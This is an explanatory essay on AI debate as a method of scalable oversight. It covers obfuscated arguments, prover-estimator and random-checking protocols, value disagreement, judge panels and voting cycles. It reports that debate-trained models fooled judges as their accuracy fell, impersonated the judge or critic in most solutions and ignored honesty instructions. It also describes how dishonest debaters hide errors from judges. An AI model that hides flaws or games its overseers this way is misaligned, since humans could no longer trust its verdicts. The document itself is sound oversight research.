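*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, mostly about tricky physics questions. In one, Barnes played both sides of a dispute about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes was sure it does if no energy is lost, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

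This was an obfuscated argument. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often construct such arguments on purpose. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, then supports it in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false claims to support almost anything. Neither side knows which claims are false.

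For example, quick tests can show that a huge number has factors without revealing what they are. If Alice claims that such a number has no factors, because there are none below some value *X* and none above it, Bob knows that one of her two claims about the ranges is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and that could take longer than anyone can wait. Whenever Alice splits a range again, he has to guess which part contains a factor.

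An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge, because it is also long and the opponent insists that it contains an error. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments about physics and already had around 30 claims in each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

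Estimates with many parts have a similar weakness. Suppose the debaters can judge a large total only roughly, and Alice overstates a count by 16. She spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 8 too high and each quarter about 4. After ten halvings there are 1,024 parts, and only about 16 contain an error. If Bob guesses which half to examine each time, he has about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching one of them. Barnes and colleagues describe this problem for counting, but a debater could hide an excess in a plan's projected benefits in the same way.

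Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough, or robust enough, for debaters to check. Experts can have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could verify.

### Asking for estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, human judgement settles the small claim that remains.

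Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, provided she got the direction of his error right. Bob loses whatever she earns. In the earlier rounds nobody knows the truth yet, so the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the estimates he gives in the next round. The stakes rise from round to round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and correcting himself later.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but not which, so he gives each range a 10% chance. Alice doesn't know which either, so she will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too high. If she splits that range in the same way, his next estimates will be only about one percentage point too high, and she will earn almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

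This makes Bob's job easier but Alice's harder, because Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting each part a little. If a plan depends on ten conditions and Bob gives each a 95% chance, the plan appears to have only about a 60% chance of working. Alice may know that all ten conditions hold, but she can show at most a five-point error in each of Bob's estimates.

Honest provers are therefore sure of winning only with stable arguments. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently. The argument is ρ-stable if

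P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

When *n* conditions must all hold, ρ is *n*. For example, if a flood defence needs all three of its pumps, and each has a 2% chance of failing, ρ is 3 and the defence's chance of failing could be as high as 6%. If any two pumps are enough, ρ is 1.5 and the chance is at most 3%, even if the pumps tend to fail together. A plan with backups is therefore easier to defend in this kind of debate.

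On average, Bob can win against false arguments, stable or unstable. When Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for a claim of fact, since the judge can remain undecided. But if the protocol rejects an argument for action, people face the consequences of inaction, which may be worse than those of acting, as when a patient goes untreated.

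Another limit of the theorem is that Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts, because Bob's computation grows roughly in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

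In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post announcing the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the same discussion, Irving said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak, in various ways, to detect the problem. He hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to expose it.

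### Checking claims at random

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debaters could still get a particular decision wrong. Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol that works for each question separately, the one in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. If the argument is robust enough, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which claims are false.

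If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim in each round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, his chance of catching her in any one debate is at least 1 in 1,024, so over 5,000 debates he would catch her at least once with a probability above 99%. If each claim rested on 99 smaller ones, there would be about 9.5 billion claims to check at the bottom level.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy here, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

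Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better on the same arguments. This makes it hard to defend a plan that depends on many conditions. If 99 conditions must all hold, ρ is 99, and Bob can do no better than check them at random. Arguing that the plan will fail is much easier, because Alice needs to identify only one condition that doesn't hold, and ρ is 1. A debater with a sound objection to a long plan therefore has a large advantage over one who correctly says that nothing will go wrong.

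### When the future can't be sampled

All these protocols end with a question to the oracle. In the 2023 protocol, the judge can ask it the same question repeatedly, which makes sense for a coin or for a study that many people can read. But a city can't build the same dam a thousand times from the same starting point and count the failures, and it has to decide whether to build before it sees even one result.

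Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss one-off actions, but their oracle can be human judgement, so the judge could ask people what they expect to happen. The judge would then be sampling people's predictions rather than actual outcomes.

This can penalise an honest forecast. Suppose Alice says that the dam has a 30% chance of going over budget, and every rater agrees. When the judge asks each rater whether it will go over budget, they all say no, because that is the more likely outcome. The sampled share of yes answers is 0%, so Alice loses, though she would have won if she had said 0%.

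The judge could instead ask the raters for probabilities and average them. Alice would then do best by predicting the average opinion, even if she knew it was wrong. Asking more raters would reduce random error but not a mistake they all share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can be extended to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. Raters might also differ because they value different things, and a share of yes votes does not distinguish differences in values from uncertainty.

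The debaters can cite firmer evidence from past cases, such as how often similar dams went over budget, and the judge can check the records. They still have to argue about which dams are similar and whether conditions have changed since. A computer model of the river can also produce as many sample futures as the judge wants, but the debaters then have to argue about its assumptions. When a decision's results arrive soon enough, a developer can reward the debaters according to what happens.

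### Weighing many weak considerations

In the original debate game, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's arguments. This works for reasoning in which every step is essential. But many decisions rest on a collection of weak considerations, and a good case can survive the loss of several. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations add up, but the researchers weren't sure that it works otherwise.

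Considerations often overlap, so their weights can't simply be added. Suppose Alice gives five reasons to think that a dam will be worth its cost, and each doubles the odds. If the reasons are independent, they raise even odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all five come from the same engineering report, together they may only double the odds, to 2 to 1, or 67%. Bob could examine each reason separately, find nothing wrong, and miss the overlap.

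Bob needs to be able to challenge how Alice combined the evidence. Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that allows this. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said, and Bob can continue the debate on that question. The judge then has to understand why overlapping evidence counts for less.

Having many considerations makes an argument more stable if most of them favour the same action. As with the published papers, ρ is about 4 when 66 of 99 equally important considerations favour a plan, but 50 when only 50 of them do. Close decisions are therefore the hardest to defend under these protocols. This matters little when two actions are about equally good, but the considerations can be almost evenly split even when a great deal is at stake.

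### Stated confidence and rare disasters

Asking debaters for probabilities creates a new incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a bridge has a 98% chance of surviving the winter. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the judge picks whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

They recommend rewarding debaters with a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with what happens. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one each time the bridge survives and about 5.3 points less each time it doesn't, which averages to about 0.09 points less per forecast. But the rule works only if someone eventually learns whether the bridge survived.

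Rare disasters are harder still. In the 2023 protocol with *K* = 1, the judge accepts any stated probability within 1/600 of the sampled share. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, Alice can say the chance is zero and pass the check, even if the sampled share is exactly 1 in 1,000.

An error this small can't turn a clear yes into a no, and the theorem requires nothing more. But in a choice between actions, the same error can outweigh every other consideration. Suppose the dam brings 5 units of benefit if it stands and 100,000 units of harm if it collapses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse means 100 units of expected harm, so the dam shouldn't be built, but building it looks worthwhile if Alice can round the risk down to zero.

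The judge could ask directly whether the risk exceeds some limit, such as 1 in 10,000. A simulator would have to run about a million times to produce 100 collapses at that rate, and the estimate would typically still be off by about 10%. Human raters could not replace the simulator, because hardly any of them would predict that the dam will collapse, whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If the judge asked them for probabilities instead, they would need to be able to tell such small risks apart.

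When a disaster could happen at any of 1,000 steps, *K* can be close to 1,000, and the proof would require about 20 trillion samples. Buhl and colleagues exclude such disasters by limiting their argument for debate to low-stakes settings. Even there, they assume good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

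## What a verdict means when people disagree about values

Two debaters might agree on a dam's cost, its chance of failing and how many homes it will flood, and the judge would still have to decide whether to build it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical analysis, gives three examples of questions for debate: how to solve a system of equations, which restaurant to visit for dinner, and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. An experimenter can mark the verdict on the equations right or wrong, but marking the verdict on immigration requires a standard for what makes it right, and there are at least four candidates.

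### Four standards for a right verdict

One standard for a verdict is the judge's present preference, which ordinary training on human feedback follows in practice. Debate then only has to supply facts the judge lacks, such as how long it takes to get a passport. But arguments can also change what people want. If Alice persuades a beach-loving traveller to care more about wildlife, the traveller prefers Bali before the debate and Alaska after it, and it isn't clear which preference should count.

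Developers can't avoid this by training debaters to leave people's opinions alone. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a system trained to have no effect on opinions would try to stop people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding information or lying. Stray also cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with AI models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Stray considers such a shift acceptable if good arguments caused it, but not if the model left out important facts.

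In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) prefer a second standard, the conclusion the judge would reach after long reflection. They imagine pointing out a person's biases, giving them all the knowledge in the world and letting them think for as long as they like. Philosophers call the end point reflective equilibrium. A debate would have to bring the judge to the same conclusion within minutes. Irving and Askell think this is possible if the judge can follow arguments that the judge could not have come up with alone. They warn that with a weaker judge, debate might amplify biases instead of removing them.

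Nobody can observe the outcome of this reflection, so experimenters can't score a verdict against it. Irving and Askell are also unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements depend only partly on reasoning. For example, the outcome might depend on which arguments a person heard first.

They expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to survive reflection. They also point out that the correct answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, for example, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. One community may expect the trustee to return at least half, and another may expect something else.

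This suggests a third standard, what a group would accept. Stray proposes a version for AI answers on controversial topics, called maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest equal approval from all sides. If 90% of a dam's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of one answer, while 65% of each side approve of another, they choose the second. To meet this standard, a debate would need a judge who could predict what each side would accept, or judges from every side.

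It is harder to accommodate opposing values in an action than in a written report. A report on a proposed dam can describe both sides of the argument, but the town either builds the dam or doesn't. Opponents might agree that the report represents them fairly and still reject its recommendation.

The fourth standard is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Moral realists, who believe in such truths, would say that a society in which everyone accepted slavery was wrong to accept it, even if reflection would not have changed anyone's mind. Debate would then need judges who move towards the truth when they hear good arguments. Irving and Askell take no position on whether moral truths exist but point out that developers can't yet train AI systems to aim at them.

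The choice of standard also affects what "honest" means. On a factual question, the honest debater has a correct answer to defend, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to moral questions.

### Can arguments correct a moral mistake?

If the standard is reflection or moral truth, a judge can start with a mistaken moral view, and the debate has to correct it. Irving and colleagues weren't sure it could. They thought a reader might easily believe that debate can tell cats from dogs but doubt that it can talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

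Irving and Askell suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are often biased, and testing whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer. One possible experiment draws on an earlier study, in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving each one a typically white or typically African American name at random. The name significantly changed an applicant's chance of hearing back. In a debate about whether to call an applicant, an argument based on the name might look obviously racist, and some judges might then set their bias aside.

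This experiment doesn't require anyone to know which applicants deserve a job. Most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so the researchers can count how often changing the name changes the verdict. But a judge who rejects every applicant over 50, whatever their name, would pass this test and still be wrong. The setting would also differ from the original study, in which the employers didn't know they were in an experiment.

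### Debating the facts and leaving the values to people

Debaters could avoid moral persuasion by arguing only about facts. Suppose a dam would cost 20 million dollars, prevent 30 million dollars of flood damage and force 50 households to move. Its net benefit is 10 million dollars before counting the harm to those households, or 200,000 dollars for each of them. The debaters can therefore agree on a conditional answer:

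build the dam if the harm to each household is worth less than $200,000.

The town decides how much weight to give that harm. If Bob shows that the dam would prevent only $25 million of damage, the threshold falls to $100,000. This works well under the first standard because people learn what their present values imply.

However, the formula already contains some value judgments. It leaves out the river's fish, treats every household alike and counts a dollar of damage the same for rich and poor residents. If Bob wants to add the fish, he has to argue that they matter, and that dispute is about values rather than facts.

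Irving and Askell believe that facts and values can't be cleanly separated in a machine-learning model. For example, a rule about treating men and women fairly works only if the system correctly identifies men and women. They cite a study of commercial gender classifiers that misclassified only 1% of white men but up to 34% of Black women. A system that made such apparently factual errors would apply the rule unfairly.

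Which facts the debaters present also matters. Stray notes that people can deceive others using only true statements. In a debate, each side can add what the other left out, but the debate has to be short, so both will choose the facts most likely to sway this particular judge.

### Letting a debater show that two plans can't be ranked

Sometimes the facts are clear and the judge still can't say which plan is better. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by admitting this and justifying it. If Alice argues that the judge can't say whether a trip to Bali or Alaska is better, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that she can't offset. If he says that Bali is cheaper, she can reply that Alaska has more wildlife, and her claim stands if the judge can't weigh money against wildlife.

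The judge also needs to distinguish options that can't be ranked from options that are tied. If the two holidays were exactly equal, a small discount on Bali would make it the better choice. If the judge still can't decide after the discount, the holidays were not equal. Bob can use this test against a debater who claims that two plans can't be ranked when the judge is merely indifferent between them.

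A debate that ends this way can still rule out bad plans. For example, a town might be unable to rank two options: moving houses away from a river, or building a dam that would save more lives but flood a burial ground. The town can still reject a second dam that would cost more than the first, save fewer lives and flood the same burial ground.

Debating one action at a time could undo this. The agent might switch from the better dam to moving the houses, since neither ranks above the other, and later switch from moving the houses to the worse dam for the same reason. Each switch looks acceptable, but together they leave the town with a plan it had good reason to reject. To prevent this, the judge would need to consider earlier options as well.

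Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. Developers would notice if debaters did this constantly, but they might miss the opposite problem, in which debaters confidently recommend a plan when they should say that the judge has no basis for choosing.

### Setting value questions aside

When the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people, Irving and Askell want the AI system either to choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or to return the question to people. They accept that this is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right at once. But they believe inaction usually works as a fallback for long-term safety, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

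Inaction favors one side, though. If a town is divided over a dam, the opponents get what they want for as long as the town waits.

Developers can also exclude value questions from the start, as Buhl and colleagues do in their safety case. Irving and Askell call giving up on some types of question "our most powerful intervention". They suggest training judges to recognise the limits of their judgement and training AI systems not to pretend to know an answer.

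This protects debate from questions it can't settle, but someone has to decide which questions those are. The answer to "Is this drug safe enough to approve?" depends on how much risk patients should accept, even though the question sounds factual. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to work on hiring, medicine and public policy, where such questions are common. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, separately from biased judgement and lack of expertise, so better-informed or less biased judges would not be enough.

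### Correcting for systematic errors

Another remedy is to expect some wrong answers from people and try to protect the verdict from them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, propose a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on at most a fraction ε of all questions.

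If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds under any such set of errors. A case for a dam would fail if it depended on one human judgement that Bob could replace, but it might hold if many separate judgements supported it. Bob's list of replacements would be too long to write down, so the researchers suggest freezing a copy of him and asking it about one question at a time. They would check a random sample to make sure that the copy doesn't replace too many answers.

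The fraction ε has to refer to some collection of questions, and the choice of collection matters. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions, or 10,000 of them. If a debate consults people only 20 times, all 20 questions could come from those 10,000, so people who are reliable in everyday life could be wrong about everything the debaters ask.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. The reply suggested comparing ordinary answers with those from larger, more expert teams given more time. Developers could also base the margin of safety on what the system can tolerate, by raising ε until useful progress stops and then lowering it slightly.

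Under the reflection standard, an answer about values is an error if the person would take it back after more thought. Comparing answers with ones given with more time and information fits this standard, but it doesn't help when people think carefully and still disagree. If, after careful thought, 60% of a town wants the dam and 40% doesn't, the developer can't call either group's answers errors without first deciding who is right.

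### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge's verdict. Irving and Askell connect this idea to Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each judge is right only 40% of the time.

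Judges who share a bias don't make independent errors. Carro and colleagues tested this on factual questions by instructing AI judges to start from true or false beliefs. On panels of copies of one model, voting preserved the error when most judges started from the false belief, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help.

Discussion didn't solve the problem either. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. On three-judge panels that were free to disagree, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed several models and personas did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though these panels had already scored 61.3% before reading the debate. Discussing the debate made almost no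 difference among human judges.

Irving and Askell also hope to find or train "superjudges", similar to superforecasters, who are amateurs with unusually accurate forecasts. Researchers could identify superjudges by testing people on questions with known answers. But choosing judges for their skill also changes whose values count. If most of the best judges are lawyers who live far from the river, the panel may reason well about the dam but give too little weight to the people who would have to move.

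### When majority verdicts run in a circle

A panel can fail to identify a best plan even if every judge has a clear and consistent ranking. Suppose three judges consider three ways to protect a town from floods.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dam | Levee | Moving the houses |
| Ben | Levee | Moving the houses | Dam |
| Chloe | Moving the houses | Dam | Levee |

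Ana and Chloe prefer the dam to the levee. Ana and Ben prefer the levee to moving the houses. Ben and Chloe prefer moving the houses to the dam. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

The order of debates then decides the result. If the dam is debated against the levee first, the dam wins but then loses to moving the houses. If the levee is debated against moving the houses first, the levee wins but then loses to the dam. If the dam is debated against moving the houses first, moving the houses wins but then loses to the levee. Whoever sets the order can choose the outcome by keeping their favourite plan out of the first debate.

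Training doesn't remove the circle. The debater who proposes second can always win, as with a single judge whose preferences run in a circle. If the debaters propose plans at the same time, the game has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, and in equilibrium each debater chooses a plan at random. A user who skipped the debate and took the first proposal would get one of the three plans by chance.

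If three judges each ranked three plans at random, a circle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. It can't arise if the judges disagree only about how much to spend and each prefers plans closer to their own ideal amount. The plan favoured by the judge with the middle ideal then beats every cheaper plan, because that judge and anyone who wants to spend more vote for it. It also beats every more expensive plan, because that judge and anyone who wants to spend less vote for it. A debate could help by showing that what seemed to be a disagreement about many things is really about cost, but it could equally create a circle by raising new considerations.

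### A town split 60 to 40

Some value questions have no right answer under the oracle protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Their theorem covers a procedure only if it ends in yes more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. Suppose the procedure's last step asks a randomly chosen resident whether to build the dam, and 60% of residents would say yes. The procedure then ends in yes 60% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If both debaters follow the rules, repeated debates about the same town and the same facts will end in approval three times in five and rejection two times in five.

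The guarantee depends on how often the whole procedure ends in yes. A 60 to 40 split at an earlier step isn't a problem in itself, because the protocol handles it like any other uncertain step.

The developer could change the last step to poll 101 residents and follow the majority. With 60% support, the procedure would end in yes about 98% of the time. The calculation is the same as for Condorcet's 101 judges, but the result is now the chance that the poll identifies the larger group, not the chance of finding the truth. At 52% support, that chance is only about 66%, and the developer would need a larger poll.

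Polling supplies the answer that the theorem requires, but only because the developer has chosen to let the majority decide. Each resident gets one vote, whether they would lose a home or save a few dollars in tax.

### Looking for agreement instead of a winner

Other researchers use AI systems to find positions that most people can accept. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts group statements from participants' opinions and revises them in response to criticism. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

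Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) go further in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* by having AI agents hold the discussion. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then speaks for them in a group. The agents take turns speaking while another AI system revises a draft.

The researchers first asked agents representing simulated people to write rules for large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 trials, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, because general statements satisfied everyone. So the researchers had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. For privacy, these were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Spending more on one meant spending less on another, which made agreement much harder.

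Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's influence by comparing the final budget with the one its simulated person wanted. The similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets on each priority. If someone wants to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later. Telling them to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. Length gave a similar advantage to the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained for debate.

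The researchers then asked 746 people in the United States to try three ways of setting a budget.

| Process | How it works | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant joins four AI agents in a discussion | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviews the participant and speaks for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviews the participant and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

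On a longer questionnaire, having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally felt their agents had represented them accurately, although one complained that theirs "was steamrolled". The other positions in each discussion came from simulated people, so participants were judging a process in which they had no real opponents to satisfy.

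Their own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. A group seeking agreement must therefore decide, like a judge after a debate, whether to count what people wanted at the start or what they want at the end. An agent that finishes its interview before the discussion begins can represent only what the person wanted at the start.

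## Honesty when debaters are rewarded by the judge's verdict

A town may want the decision it would reach after long reflection, or the one most residents could accept, but the debaters are rewarded only when the judge sides with them. Training therefore moves them towards whatever persuades the judge.

### What winning rewards

For two actions *a* and *b*, let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the judge prefers *a* after both debaters have made the best arguments they can. A debater who proposes *a* against *b* wins with that probability. If both propose the same action, each wins half the time. Suppose that some action *a*\* satisfies

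*W*(*a*\*, *b*) > 1/2 for every other action *b*.

A debater who proposes *a*\* has at least an even chance of winning, and one who proposes anything else against it will lose more often than not, so in equilibrium both propose *a*\*. If no action beats every other more often than not, the judge's preferences contain a cycle or a tie.

The recommended action is also the best one if the judge, after hearing good arguments, chooses the best action over each rival more than half the time, so 51% is enough. But this must hold for the decision at hand. Suppose a judge usually chooses correctly on nine decisions out of ten and usually chooses wrongly on the tenth. Debaters who can identify the tenth will give bad advice on it every time. Debaters can also gain by appealing to a judge's known opinions, an effect that experiments on disputed questions have measured.

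### A harm that is hard to explain

Suppose plan A brings a town benefits worth 6 and does harm worth 4, so it is really worth 2. Plan B is worth 4. Anyone can see plan A's benefits, but the harm depends on how sediment moves along a river. Even after hearing the best explanation, the judge grasps it with a probability of only 0.3. A judge who grasps the harm compares 2 with 4 and picks B. Otherwise the judge compares 6 with 4 and picks A. Alice's chances of winning are therefore:

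| | Bob recommends A | Bob recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice recommends A | 50% | 70% |
| Alice recommends B | 30% | 50% |

Alice wins 20 percentage points more often by recommending A, whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both recommend A. They can do this without saying anything false, and the town gets 2 instead of 4.

If the developer had assigned one plan to each debater, the judge would have chosen B 30% of the time, for an average value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. When the debaters choose for themselves, both recommend A because the judge favors it more often, so the value is always 2. Letting them choose would help if the judge grasped the harm 60% of the time. Assigned debaters would then produce an average of 3.2, while debaters who chose for themselves would both recommend B and produce 4.

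Debate is supposed to prevent such mistakes because Bob can win by exposing the harm. He has a reason to look for a clearer explanation, and B becomes the winning recommendation if he finds one that works more than half the time. But 0.3 is already the probability that the judge understands the harm after Bob's best attempt. Once both debaters have learned to recommend A, a judge who only compares their plans gives neither a reason to mention the harm.

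Irving and colleagues also want the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Bob could then recommend A himself and still win by pointing out what Alice had left out. But Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one exposed argument. A judge who has seen Alice's weaker argument refuted may still believe her more emotional one.

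A debater that knows about a flaw may still be unable to get the judge to see it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to classify maths solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

Instructing the debaters to be honest is not enough either. In the maths experiments, the reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions, and the critic ended up quibbling just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward could also override instructions to give wrong answers. Solvers given such instructions learned to ignore them and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

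The theoretical guarantees take human judgement as their standard, so they don't remove the problem. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, but an honest debater has to build on the answers people would give. If most people would deny that the sediment matters, honesty in this sense leads to plan A. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires doing more with human judgement than querying it as an oracle.

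### Errors that no answer key reveals

In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge increasingly approved of the model trained without a critic while the model's accuracy fell. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of training. Without those answers, the rising approval would have looked like progress. The researchers point out that a developer who lacks them can't tell when a model has begun to fool the judge, or which version of the model to keep.

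Some of the symptoms were visible without an answer key. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. But a debater who wins by describing real benefits and leaving out an obscure harm shows no such signs.

When debaters argue over plans, evidence about which plan was better may never appear. If the town carries out plan A and gets 2, the result looks like a modest success, and nobody learns that plan B would have produced 4. A developer could wait and reward the debaters according to results, but would still see the results of only one plan.

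Kenton and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to value judgements, where a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective questions in a design that could not measure the judge's accuracy. Comparing two plans side by side does not protect the judge from being misled either. In a version of the maths experiment with no critic, the model fooled the judge sooner when the judge saw two solutions at once instead of one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

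### When the truth wins

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse when the winning answer is true. Their simplest model, feature debate, represents the world as a long list of facts. The correct answer to the debated question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these facts, such as how satisfied a diner would be with a restaurant. Both debaters know all the facts. They state their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one fact each, for *N* rounds. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a fact, because the judge can check it.

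The judge updates an estimate correctly after each fact, but doesn't allow for the debaters' having chosen which facts to reveal. If the final estimate is *f̂* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's reward is

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|.

A debater therefore gains by being closer than the opponent to the judge's final estimate, wherever the truth lies.

If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, both debaters tell the truth, because either could reveal all of them alone. This can fail with *N* + 1 relevant facts, and Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then be as large as the scale allows. Suppose a flood plan works only if four conditions hold. All four do, but each debater can reveal only three facts. Alice reveals three of the conditions, and Bob uses his turns on irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks that a condition like the fourth holds only 5% of the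 time, the judge ends up 95% sure that the plan will fail. Alice can't correct this, because Bob has said nothing false for her to expose and she has no turns left.

Bob can also use up Alice's turns. Suppose he reveals a crack in the bedrock, a rare problem that would normally rule the plan out. The judge's estimate drops sharply and stays low until Alice reveals the equally rare facts that make the crack harmless. If there are four such facts and she has only three turns, she can't reveal them all.

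On other questions, each new fact reverses the conclusion. If the judge considers further surprises unlikely, they are confident after every statement and keep changing sides, so whoever speaks last wins. A developer can test for this without knowing the right answer by swapping the debaters' speaking order. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if the swap changes the rewards much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since the debate isn't working if the last statement still changes that opinion.

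Passing these tests proves little. In the example of the four conditions, the judge ends up at 5% no matter who speaks first. The speaking order doesn't affect the choice between plans A and B either.

People often weigh a plan by listing its pros and cons, which Kovařík and Carey model as independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then reveals their strongest evidence first, and the order doesn't matter. But the judge still goes wrong if the evidence left unrevealed favours one side. Suppose there are three reasons to build a dam, each quadrupling the odds that it is worthwhile, and ten reasons against, each halving them. If the judge starts from even odds and each debater gives three reasons, the debate ends at 64 to 8 in favour, or 89%. All thirteen reasons together give odds of 64 to 1,024, or about 6%.

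Here the judge can notice the danger. If Bob's third reason is as strong as his first, he may have many more like it. When the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, any evidence they have left is no stronger than the last piece they showed, so a judge who knows roughly how many considerations exist can calculate the largest possible error.

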